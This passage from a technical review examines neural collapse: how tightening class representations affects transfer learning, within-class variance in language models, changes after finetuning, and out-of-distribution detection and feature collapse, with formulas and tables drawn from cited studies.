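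Later work looked for the causes of class collapse. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) examines the role of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour simple solutions. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives a formula for the within-class variance at the lowest possible loss, and uses it to recommend training settings that keep this variance above zero. The variances measured in its experiments match the formula. However, subclasses can be indistinguishable even when this variance is above zero, as in network B.

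### The dispute over collapse and transfer

A wider dispute about whether collapse helps or harms transfer ran from about 2020 to 2024, mostly over image classifiers that are small by current standards. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, provided the main evidence of harm. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses and measured class separation as

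$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs of images. Full collapse gives a value of 1. Ordinary cross-entropy gave 0.349, the lowest of the nine, and squared error gave 0.845, the highest.

They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on eight other image collections. The more a loss had separated the ImageNet classes, the less accurate the probes tended to be (rank correlation −0.93). On a collection of car models, probe accuracy was 60.3% for the network trained with cross-entropy and 15.3% for the one trained with squared error, although the two networks were about equally accurate on ImageNet.

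Different losses could affect transfer for other reasons, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied one setting, the temperature, within a single loss. This loss scores an image for each class by taking the cosine between the image's representation and that class's weight vector, then dividing by the temperature. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a higher temperature lowers the maximum score, and the network has to align each representation more closely with its class's weight vector to lower the loss.

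| Temperature | Class separation | ImageNet accuracy | Car models | Flowers | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.358 | 77.0% | 58.5% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.04 | 0.562 | 77.6% | 45.1% | 82.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 63.2% | 89.3% |

Tightening the classes further, from the third row to the fourth, leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged but lowers the car-model probe's accuracy by almost 20 points. Distinctions that weren't labelled in training become much harder to read. Accuracy on pet breeds barely drops, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so the network was trained to tell them apart.

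These results look more like erasure than shrinkage. Kornblith and colleagues used held-out examples to choose the strength of the probe's weight penalty, so the probe could use large weights when small differences were informative. Uniform shrinkage should therefore have reduced accuracy only slightly. The distinctions between car models must have become small relative to other variation, or have taken a form that a linear probe can't detect.

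The damage was confined to the end of the network. Representations in roughly the first two thirds of the layers were very similar across loss functions. When Kornblith and colleagues finetuned the whole network on each new collection, average accuracy ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4% across the nine losses. The earlier layers therefore still provided the information useful for the new tasks, even when the last layer had lost much of it.

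Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse is helpful. They studied few-shot learning, in which a classifier must learn new classes from a handful of examples. For two classes with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, they define

$$V=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2},$$

which is small when both classes are tight compared with the distance between them. They prove that if a network's training classes are tight in this sense, new classes from the same source should be fairly tight too, provided that the network trained on enough classes with enough examples each. A classifier that assigns inputs to the nearest class mean then needs few examples. With $k$ new classes and $n$ examples of each, its error is at most

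$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

This bound is loose. With five classes and five examples of each, $V=0.01$ guarantees only that the error is below 77%, and $V=0.001$ guarantees an error below 8%. Stronger assumptions about the shape of the classes give much tighter bounds.

Galanti, György and Hutter trained networks on 5 to 60 classes, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to a few examples of new classes. Networks trained on more classes were more accurate on the new ones. Their representations clustered less tightly within each training class but more tightly within each new class.

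Kornblith and colleagues measured collapse in the classes a network was trained on and found that tighter classes were associated with worse transfer. The few-shot experiments instead measured it in new classes, where tightness was associated with better transfer. A network that distinguishes 60 kinds of object must keep more features than one that distinguishes five, and some of these features also separate kinds it has never seen. The new classes in these experiments were also separate categories, not subtypes of an old one. The theory gives no reason to expect that a network trained on "dog" will keep huskies and poodles apart.

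In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the NC1 ratio of frozen networks on the new task's data, along with probe accuracy. Networks with a lower ratio had more accurate probes across several architectures and datasets. The same pattern held across layers of the same network.

On the original training data, the relation was reversed. Networks with more variation inside the old classes transferred better, but in one experiment the benefit stopped once the NC1 ratio reached about 1.0. In another experiment, it continued past 2.0. Li and colleagues point to an untrained network as the extreme case. Its representations vary greatly within each class but don't separate any classes well, so they are of little use for a new task.

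### Tightness before and after finetuning

Li and colleagues also report how much finetuning tightened the classes of the new task. They compared pretrained networks with the same networks after finetuning all the weights, and computed the NC1 ratio on the training images of the new task:

| Network and new task | NC1 ratio, pretrained | NC1 ratio, finetuned | Accuracy, linear probe on the pretrained network | Accuracy, finetuned |
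|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.81 | 0.04 | 85.4% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 18.40 | 0.06 | 65.4% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-50, pet breeds | 1.49 | 0.12 | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| Vision transformer, aircraft | 17.90 | 3.33 | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Vision transformer, textures | 1.99 | 0.97 | 74.9% | 77.4% |

The ratio fell about 300-fold for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 but only by half for the vision transformer on textures. So finetuning can collapse representations much more than Hill and colleagues saw, at least on training images, and the amount of collapse varies widely with the network and the task.

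Tighter classes usually came with higher accuracy, but the pet breeds are an exception. Finetuning all of ResNet-50 made these classes about 12 times tighter and lowered accuracy by more than four points. Retraining only one layer and passing its output directly to the classifier left the classes looser, with a ratio of 0.39, and reached 92.1% accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest making representations as collapsed as possible on the new training data, and this result counts against that as a general rule. They also warn that finetuning a whole network on few examples can lead to overfitting, which would tighten the representations of the training images without improving those of new images.

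These measurements don't show whether finetuning shrank or erased the detail inside the new classes. To find out, a researcher would need to probe for hidden subclasses, such as coat colours within pet breeds, before and after finetuning. The experiments with merged or coarse labels are similar, but those networks learned from the coarse labels from the start. A pretrained network already represents many subclasses when finetuning begins, so it may have more detail to preserve.

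### Detail that moves elsewhere

Newer research looks at where in a network the lost detail might remain. Some of it studies projection heads, small networks that developers attach to the end of a model during training without labels. The training loss applies only to the head's output and penalizes differences between the outputs for altered copies of the same image. After training, developers discard the head and use the representation from the layer before it.

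*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares the representations before and after the projection head of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The squared spread among rotated copies of the same image was 21.85 times smaller after the head. Most of this was general shrinkage, since distances fell by a factor of 4.76 between copies and 3.89 between classes. Relative to the distances between classes, the distances between copies shrank by a factor of only 1.22.

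The head nevertheless made the representation less informative. A linear probe for the ten image classes was 52.3% accurate before the head and 37.6% after it. A small nonlinear network used as the probe scored 55.5% and 43.6%. Its advantage over the linear probe grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points, which Chaudhry takes as evidence that the head partly tangles information instead of simply erasing it. But the nonlinear probe also lost 11.9 points, so tangling that this probe could undo accounts for only a small part of the loss. The probes tested for class, not the angle of rotation, so they don't show directly whether the angle can still be recovered.

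Work on projection heads and the experiments of Kornblith and colleagues both suggest that when the last layer has lost a distinction, it is worth looking a few layers earlier, where the training loss acts less directly.

Detail can also move sideways within one layer, into directions that the classifier doesn't use. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, designed a training penalty with this effect. For classes of equal size, it reduces to

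$$\mathcal L_s=\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mu_c^\top\,\Sigma_W\,\mu_c ,$$

so it discourages within-class variation only along the class means. Variation in any other direction costs nothing.

They trained ResNet-18 networks to identify eight types of blood cell and then blurred, darkened or otherwise corrupted the test images. With ordinary weight decay, 61.0% of the variance caused by the corruptions lay in the directions that carry the class signal, compared with 16.3% with the added penalty. Nine tenths of the variance was spread over 33 directions instead of 11, so the penalty had moved the variation to other directions without squeezing it into fewer of them. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same.

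The displaced variation was mostly separate from the class signal, so Kirti and Zylberberg could remove it. They used separate images to estimate the ten main directions of corruption, then deleted those directions from the representations of the test images. This raised accuracy on corrupted images from 60.9% to 69.3%. In networks trained with ordinary weight decay, the same procedure lowered accuracy because the corruptions overlapped with the signal.

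Kirti and Zylberberg did not test whether their penalty preserves subtypes of blood cell. In principle, it should treat differences between subtypes the same way it treats blur, since both are within-class variation. A network could then have a low NC1 ratio in the trace form while subtype differences stay at full size in the remaining directions, where a probe could still read them.

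## Why language models keep variation within a class

A language model also ends in a classifier, but its classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. At each position in a text, the model computes a vector from the context, which is all the text so far, and the classifier turns this vector into a probability for every token. The label is the token that comes next in the text. A class is therefore all the contexts followed by the same token. For example, "She poured the" and "Brazil exports a lot of" are in the same class when the next word is "coffee".

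Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse and point out that language modelling meets none of them. One condition is enough dimensions, since a simplex frame needs almost as many dimensions as classes. Their example dataset, TinyStories, consists of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and has 29,233 classes, one for each distinct token, but the widest model in the study had only 1,024 dimensions. Another condition is that the classes are equal in size, but these average 16,000 examples with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. A third is that training continues long after the model stops making errors, whereas language models usually see each text only a few times.

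The remaining condition for full collapse is that identical inputs have identical labels. More than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of those continue with a comma, so the same input has different labels. This alone rules out full collapse. The model always computes the same vector for the same words, so if every example's vector equaled its class mean, the comma and its alternatives would have the same mean, and the classifier couldn't tell them apart.

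### What the next-token loss rewards

The unconstrained features model shows what happens instead. Let $p_x(t)$ be the probability that token $t$ follows context $x$, and let $q_t(h)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to $t$ when the representation is $h$. If all contexts are equally common and the classifier is fixed, the part of the objective that depends on the representation of $x$ is, up to a constant factor,

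$$\varphi_x(h)=-\sum_t p_x(t)\log q_t(h)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|h\|^2 .$$

As in the proof of NC1, this function has a single minimum. With class labels, that minimum is the same for the whole class, but with text it depends on the whole distribution of possible next tokens. Two contexts belong at the same point if the same tokens can follow them with the same probabilities, not just if the same token followed each of them once.

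Suppose a comma follows one context with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.99, and only one other token is possible in each case. To predict these probabilities, a model must give the comma a higher score than the other token, by $\ln 3$ (about 1.1) in the first context and $\ln 99$ (about 4.6) in the second. The model computes these scores from the vector that represents each context, so the two vectors must differ even though both contexts belong to the class "comma".

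Next-token prediction also preserves similarities between contexts. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) shows that the representations of contexts followed by similar sets of words become more aligned during training, even if the words follow with different frequencies. "She poured the" and "He drank the" would move closer together because "coffee", "tea" and "wine" can follow both.

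### The case for collapse with scale

To test whether language models approach collapse anyway, Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on the stories. Variation within token classes, relative to the distances between class means, fell sharply with wider models and longer training. The class means also spread out more evenly, and the classifier more often chose the token with the nearest class mean. These changes correlated with better predictions on new stories. Wu and Papyan concluded that the properties of neural collapse emerge with scale, although none of their models reached full collapse.

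However, their measure of within-class variation depends on the scale of the vectors, because it divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means instead of the usual second power. Doubling the length of every vector cuts the measure to a quarter, even though the classes are no tighter relative to the distances between them.

Abrahao (2026) reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the same exponent produced a false result in an earlier version of the paper. Variation within groups of tokens had seemed to fall 145-fold from the smallest to the largest model of one family. A factor of 64 came from the largest model's vectors having eight times as many entries as the smallest's. With the usual exponent, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

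Abrahao did not recompute Wu and Papyan's results. But Wu and Papyan report that their class means grew longer with model width and training, which would lower their measure of within-class variance even if the classes kept the same shape. The trend in that measure is therefore weak evidence of collapse. The evenly spread means and the nearest-mean rule are stronger evidence, since neither changes when all vectors are rescaled.

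### Where the variance lies

Abrahao instead divides the total variance into shares, which don't depend on vector length. The study covers 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and uses the next-to-last layer's representations of Wikipedia text. A clustering algorithm sorts the tokens into ten categories according to their class means.

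Let token $c$ occur $n_c$ times, with class mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ around it. Let $m_k$ be the mean of category $k$, $N_k$ the number of examples in it, and $\mu_G$ the global mean. The total variance is then proportional to the sum of three terms:

$$V_{\text{within}}=\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2,\qquad V_{\text{identity}}=\sum_c n_c\|\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\|^2,\qquad V_{\text{between}}=\sum_k N_k\|m_k-\mu_G\|^2 .$$

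If one category contained pronouns, the first term would include the differences among all the contexts that "she" follows. The second would include the difference between the average "she" context and the average "he" context. The third would include the difference between pronouns and other categories.

| Model | Within token | Token identity | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
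| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance lies within single tokens and 4% to 12% lies between categories. GPT-2 XL is the exception, and Abrahao treats it as a degenerate case because its category means lie almost on one line. In the other models, the variance within token classes is about 4 to 11 times the variance between them, and no family shows a consistent trend with size. The shares barely change when the analysis covers about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500.

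The categories are less certain than the shares of variance. Clustering finds groups in any elongated cloud of points, and random clouds with the same overall shape gave separations nearly as strong as the real data. But grouping by part of speech, which requires no clustering, divided the variance in broadly the same way.

### A lower bound from information

Abrahao also proves that some of this variation is unavoidable. Take a category with just two tokens, such as "he" and "she", and let $q(h)$ be the probability of "he" given that one of the two comes next. It depends on the representation through $u^\top h$, where $u$ is the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors and has length at most $R$. Let $\bar q$ be the average of $q(h)$ over contexts. The information that context carries about the choice is

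$$I=\mathbb E\left[q\log\frac{q}{\bar q}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\bar q}\right].$$

It is zero if the model always gives the same probability, and grows as context does more to settle the choice. If $D$ is the average squared distance of the representations from the category's mean, then

$$D\;\ge\;\frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I .$$

The proof has three steps. A standard inequality shows that the variance of $q$ is at least $\bar q(1-\bar q)I$, so the probabilities must vary when contexts are informative. The function that turns scores into probabilities has a slope of at most 1/4, so the variance of $u^\top h$ is at least 16 times the variance of $q$. Finally, the variance of $u^\top h$ is at most $R^2D$.

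For example, suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. The information is about 0.37 nats and the bound is $1.47/R^2$. The smallest spread that can produce these probabilities is about $4.83/R^2$, so the bound is correct but loose. Abrahao checked the underlying inequality on 286 token pairs in four models. It held for every pair, and the typical variance was 21 times the minimum.

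For categories with more than two tokens, the bound is only a conjecture. Abrahao expects it to weaken quickly as categories grow. With about 500 tokens, it would be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker than the bound for two tokens.

The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out the collapse of a category whose tokens depend on context, but allows a single token's class to collapse. All the "he" contexts could sit near one point and all the "she" contexts near another, since the distance between the points supplies the required spread. Yet most of the measured variance lies within single tokens, and the better explanation for that variance is that contexts followed by the same token usually allow different continuations. The bound also shrinks as the classifier's weights grow, so it sets no minimum for a relative measure such as the NC1 ratio.

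Abrahao's measurements fit this narrower reading. In four models and several groupings of tokens, categories in which context carried more information had token means further apart. The rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.85 in every grouping with more than ten categories. Total variance within a category was not consistently related to this information. When tokens were grouped by part of speech, the information measured in one model also predicted the spread of token means in another, in all 12 pairings, so the relation doesn't arise simply from measuring both quantities in the same model.

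### An average that proves nothing

Category means could still form a simplex frame while the contexts around them vary. Researchers sometimes test for this by subtracting the global mean and checking whether the average cosine between pairs of means is close to $-1/(K-1)$ for $K$ categories. Abrahao shows that this test is empty. The centred means $\tilde v_k$ add up to zero, so

$$0=\Big\|\sum_k\tilde v_k\Big\|^2=\sum_k\|\tilde v_k\|^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\tilde v_j^\top\tilde v_k .$$

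If all $K$ vectors have length $r$, the first sum is $Kr^2$. The second sum has $K(K-1)$ terms and must equal $-Kr^2$, so the average cosine is $-1/(K-1)$ however the vectors are arranged.

The average cosine between class means is not enough to show that they form a simplex frame. If four means lie at the corners of a square centred on the origin, neighbouring corners have a cosine of 0 and opposite corners a cosine of −1, so the average over the six pairs is −1/3. A regular tetrahedron, the true simplex frame for four classes, has the same average, but its cosines are all equal. Papyan and colleagues measured how much the cosines varied between pairs in their image classifiers, along with other properties. Abrahao's earlier version had treated an average of about −0.10 for ten categories as evidence of a simplex frame, but random groupings of the same tokens matched the simplex value just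 as closely.

### Categories rise, fall and partly return

The between-category share is similar across finished models but changes a lot during pretraining. Abrahao tracked it through saved checkpoints of Pythia models in six sizes. The share started at about 3%, rose abruptly between training steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps. It then fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six sizes it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, for example from 6.5% to 11.4% in the 160-million-parameter model. The one-billion-parameter model ended at 4.6% without recovering. The models' predictions improved throughout pretraining.

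Abrahao then set criteria in advance for a second model family and tested them on OLMo-2-1B. The between-category share was 20.1% after a billion tokens of text, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after 4 trillion. The results met three of the four criteria. The categories came from the finished model, which could make the late recovery look larger than it was, but grouping by part of speech showed the same rise, fall and partial recovery. Abrahao suggests that the model still needs category structure to make good predictions, though no experiment tests whether this is the cause.

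Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, report a different outcome in artificial languages. They argue that a long context almost never occurs twice, so each is seen with only one continuation. Then $p_x$ puts all its weight on one token, and the proof of NC1 applies again. In one experiment, small transformers learned 800 sequences with eight labels such as "red circle" and "red square". After 30 passes through the data, labels that shared a colour or shape lay closer together. By 10,000 passes this similarity had weakened, and the labels in the largest models approached equal spacing.

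Those models saw the same small set of examples thousands of times, whereas a language model in pretraining mostly sees new text. It can't rely on memorising the one continuation of each context, so it has to predict which continuations are plausible. This could explain why the category structure persists in Pythia and OLMo-2, but Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis leave open how their results carry over to fresh data.

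### Written responses and class labels

Finetuning on written responses still uses the next-token loss. A request usually has many good replies, and even within one reply several words may fit at each position, so full collapse is not the best solution for predicting new replies. With a small finetuning set and many passes, the model could memorise the single reply to each request, and training would again favour collapse. But this would group contexts by their next token. Training would not push two complaints about late parcels to the same point unless their replies continued in the same way.

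Replacing the token classifier with a classification head that sorts messages into "complaint" and "order" gives every complaint the same target. Training then pulls representations towards their class means, as it does in an image classifier. The collapse can be incomplete, and the finetuned BERT classifiers of Hill and colleagues stayed well short of it. A model without a classification head also learns class labels if it is trained to answer every message with the single word "complaint" or "order".

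This contrast is an inference from the two objectives. Abrahao measured only pretrained models and acknowledges not measuring instruction-tuned ones, which are trained to follow requests. A direct test would be to finetune the same language model once with each objective and compare the within-class variance for the same labels.

### Language models before and after finetuning

Most existing comparisons measure the effective rank of representations across many texts, which would be very small if the representations collapsed completely onto a few classes. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed an eight-billion-parameter Llama model through the Tülu 3.1 training recipe. The effective rank rose steadily during finetuning on written responses, rose again during training on pairs of preferred and rejected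 replies, and fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared Mistral-7B and four OLMo-2 models with versions finetuned on written responses. It found that effective rank varied across layers in nearly the same way before and after finetuning, and that the representations changed mainly in the last layers. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that effective rank in the later half of three Qwen models was 12% to 19% lower after post-training (all training after pretraining). The studies used different texts and ways of summarising a text as a vector, so their results aren't directly comparable, but neither shows the near-total loss of dimensions that would occur if representations collapsed onto a few points.

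A change in effective rank is also a poor guide to what a model still represents. Li, Zheng and colleagues prove this by multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the next step of the computation. The network's outputs and the accuracy of an unpenalised linear probe stay the same, but the effective rank can change greatly. In the Qwen models, linear probes recovered the model's running estimate of a hidden process behind the text almost as well after post-training as before. A higher rank isn't necessarily good either. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes cases in which variance spreads over more directions while predictions on new text get worse.

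*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) bears more directly on whether finetuning tightens classes. It compared eight pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on groups of related prompts. Tuning separated the groups more clearly in all eight pairs along the few directions in which prompts differed most. In the thousands of remaining directions, prompts from the same group were typically further apart in angle than prompts from different groups, and tuning strengthened this pattern in seven of the eight pairs. A plot of only the main directions would therefore show tighter groups but not the variation elsewhere.

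Even the direction of the change can depend on the model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a silhouette score, which is higher when examples lie closer to their own group than to others, for texts expressing different emotions. The score rose from 0.044 to 0.091 with instruction tuning in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but it was lower in the tuned version of a Gemma model (0.038) than in the untuned version (0.089). The change can also depend on the text. *Less is More* (2025) found that further training RoBERTa to fill in missing words lowered the local dimension of its representations only on the kind of text used for that training.

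The closest experiment to a classification head on a language model comes from Li, Zheng and colleagues. They pretrained small transformers to predict sequences generated by two hidden variables, then finetuned them on answers that depended on only one. Finetuning made the model's answers much less sensitive to the ignored variable and reduced that variable's share of the variance to 13% of its earlier value. Yet the part of the variable that helps predict the next token remained 98% as readable as before. The part that matters only for later tokens was 75% as readable, and it almost disappeared when they trained ten times longer with very strong weight decay.

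## Detecting inputs and features nobody anticipated

A network finetuned to sort photographs into dogs and cats can surprise its users in two ways. It may confidently label a chest X-ray "cat", though the X-ray belongs to neither class. Or it may have learned to recognise one kennel's watermark, which appears on many of the photographs labelled "dog". Spotting the X-ray is out-of-distribution detection, in which a detector compares an input with the known classes and accepts or rejects it. Finding the watermark is feature discovery, in which a researcher has to notice that some photographs within a known class share something the labels don't record.

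Collapse can make unanticipated inputs easier to detect and unanticipated features harder to detect. Suppose a model is finetuned to classify images into two classes, one of which is dogs. An X-ray stands out if its representation lies far from both class means, which is easier to see when each class is tightly clustered. A watermark on some of the dog images appears only as a difference among the representations of dogs, and collapse removes that variation.

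### Empty space around a class

Suppose a detector accepts an input if its representation lies within a distance $r$ of some class mean. There are $C$ classes whose acceptance regions don't overlap, and novel inputs fall evenly throughout a surrounding ball of radius $R$ in $k$ dimensions. The share of novel inputs that the detector wrongly accepts is

$$C\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^k .$$

With three classes in a plane and $r/R=0.3$, that share is 27%. If the classes contract enough to halve $r$, the share falls below 7%. In nine dimensions, halving $r$ would divide the share by 512.

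This calculation assumes that training contracts the known classes without moving novel inputs. But the same network processes both, and if training also halves the distances from novel inputs to the class means, the detector gains nothing. The radius must also be large enough to accept new images of the known classes, which Hui and colleagues found were more spread out than the training images.

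Some recent detectors are designed around this geometry. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that patterns associated with collapse appear well before training fully converges, so a detector can use them in ordinary networks. *BootOOD* (2025) points out that many such methods assume that novel inputs lie in different directions from known ones.

### Separate layers for detection and transfer

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence that collapse helps detection. Harun and colleagues trained several image networks on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and tested them on eight other datasets, including images of flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. Because they trained the networks from scratch rather than finetuning them, the study concerns collapse in general.

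Their detector uses the energy score. If $f_k(x)$ is the network's score for class $k$, then

$$S(x)=\log\sum_k \exp\left(f_k(x)\right),$$

and the detector accepts inputs for which $S(x)$ is high. (The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, but this rule works only without it.) The energy score retains information that the class probabilities lose. Class scores of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, but their energy scores are 2.4 and 12.4.

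Harun and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of images from known classes. The detection error is the share of images from outside those classes that it also accepts, so a detector that scored images at random would have an error of 95%. To measure transfer, Harun and colleagues trained probes on frozen representations to classify the outside images into their own classes, such as 102 kinds of flower.

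They divided each network into an encoder, which should stay spread out, and a projector after it, which should collapse. An entropy regulariser keeps the encoder's representations apart. It scales each representation in a batch of $N$ to unit length, giving $\bar z_n$, and adds to the loss a multiple of

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\neq n}\|\bar z_n-\bar z_i\| .$$

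Halving the distance between an example and its nearest neighbour adds about 0.69 to that example's penalty, and the penalty grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, which prevents exact collapse. But the regulariser doesn't depend on what the images show, so, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, spreading out a class doesn't necessarily keep similar examples together.

The projector has two layers whose weights form simplex frames and stay fixed during training. Its output is rescaled to unit length. This should reduce accuracy only slightly, as with the fixed classifier of Zhu and colleagues. In the VGG17 network, the fixed projector strengthened collapse, though a simplex frame in the weights doesn't guarantee tight classes. The NC1 ratio fell from 0.498 with a trainable projector to 0.393 with the fixed one, and the detection error fell from 74.0% to 65.1%.

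| Network and layer | NC1 ratio | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.175 | 41.85% | 87.62% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.393 | 66.36% | 65.10% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.762 | 47.72% | 86.17% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.341 | 63.08% | 69.70% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.769 | 52.63% | 90.89% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.748 | 63.53% | 83.16% |

In all three networks, the more collapsed layer was better for detection and worse for transfer. Across the layers of VGG17, using four of the eight outside collections, stronger collapse correlated with better detection (0.77) and worse transfer (−0.60). But later layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of collapse.

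Transfer error is also only an indirect measure of feature discovery, because the probes learn from labels for the new classes, whereas someone looking for an unknown watermark has no such labels. But both tasks depend on detail that the training labels don't require, so the projector's poor transfer suggests it may be poor for feature discovery too.

### Results that don't fit

Comparing whole networks instead of layers gives a less orderly picture. The detection errors below all come from the network's final representation:

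| Network | NC1 ratio | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary | 0.766 | 94.92% |
| VGG17, full method | 0.393 | 65.10% |
| VGG17, projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.37% |
| VGG17, no entropy regulariser | 0.260 | 67.46% |
| VGG17, classifier also fixed to a simplex frame | 0.088 | 69.49% |
| ViT-Tiny, ordinary | 2.467 | 90.17% |
| ViT-Tiny, full method | 2.748 | 83.16% |

The modified vision transformer detects novel images better than the ordinary one, although its NC1 ratio is slightly higher. Among the VGG17 networks, the most collapsed isn't the best detector, and two networks with nearly equal NC1 ratios differ by 22 percentage points. The ordinary VGG17 performs at chance, while the modified network's encoder has a lower error of 87.62% despite being less collapsed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from effects of the method other than collapse, such as class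 scores that suit the energy score better.

Even the best of these detectors accepts about two thirds of the outside images, and every version misses around 99% of the aircraft. Aircraft may resemble a known class, because one of the 100 training classes is "wing" and ImageNet's wing photographs mostly show aeroplane wings. The pets collection also includes boxers and Chihuahuas, which are among the training classes, so accepting these images isn't really a mistake.

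Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that tighter classes made detection worse. Ray trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between each example and its class centre. The detector relied mainly on the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. This measures distance relative to the spread in each direction, so shrinking all distances by the same factor has no effect on it. CenterLoss improved classification but lowered the average AUROC from 0.9483 to 0.9366. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random novel input as more unusual than a random known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference is small and comes from one small dataset. The detector had also trained on photographs of house numbers, one of the three kinds of novel image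 in the test.

Researchers also disagree about what earlier results mean. Harun and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus as evidence that scaling representations to unit length improves detection by causing collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that representations close to collapse harm detection and that the scaling partly reverses this effect.

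### Novel inputs that land on known classes

Empty space around the classes helps detect novel inputs only if the network maps them there. The network may instead map them onto the representations of known inputs, a failure that researchers in uncertainty estimation call feature collapse. Later papers credit the term to *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). Feature collapse differs from neural collapse, which brings together known inputs of the same class, and either can occur without the other.

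Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give a simple illustration of feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two clouds of points in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the plane onto a line, and a point from an empty part of the plane landed on top of one of the classes. A detector that reads only this representation cannot tell such a point from a member of the class.

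They also tested models that place a Gaussian process on top of a network. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that grows less certain as a representation moves away from those of the training examples. With an unconstrained network trained on CIFAR-10, the model distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing. With a constrained network, the AUROC was 0.959. The unconstrained model's classification accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 95.7% for the constrained one, so accuracy gave little sign of the failure. But the two networks had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also show that the Gaussian process's own training objective encourages feature collapse, so class labels weren't the only cause.

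The constraint requires distances between representations to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$L_1\,d(x,y)\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(y)\|\;\le\;L_2\,d(x,y),\qquad L_1>0.$$

The lower bound prevents different inputs from mapping to the same point, and the upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large jumps. A ResNet can approximate this if each block is limited in how strongly it responds to changes. If a block's correction $g(x)$ changes by at most a fraction $q<1$ of any change in its input $x$, then the block's output $x+g(x)$ changes by at least $1-q$ times the change in $x$. This guarantee weakens with depth, so with $q=0.5$, ten blocks could still shrink a distance about a thousandfold.

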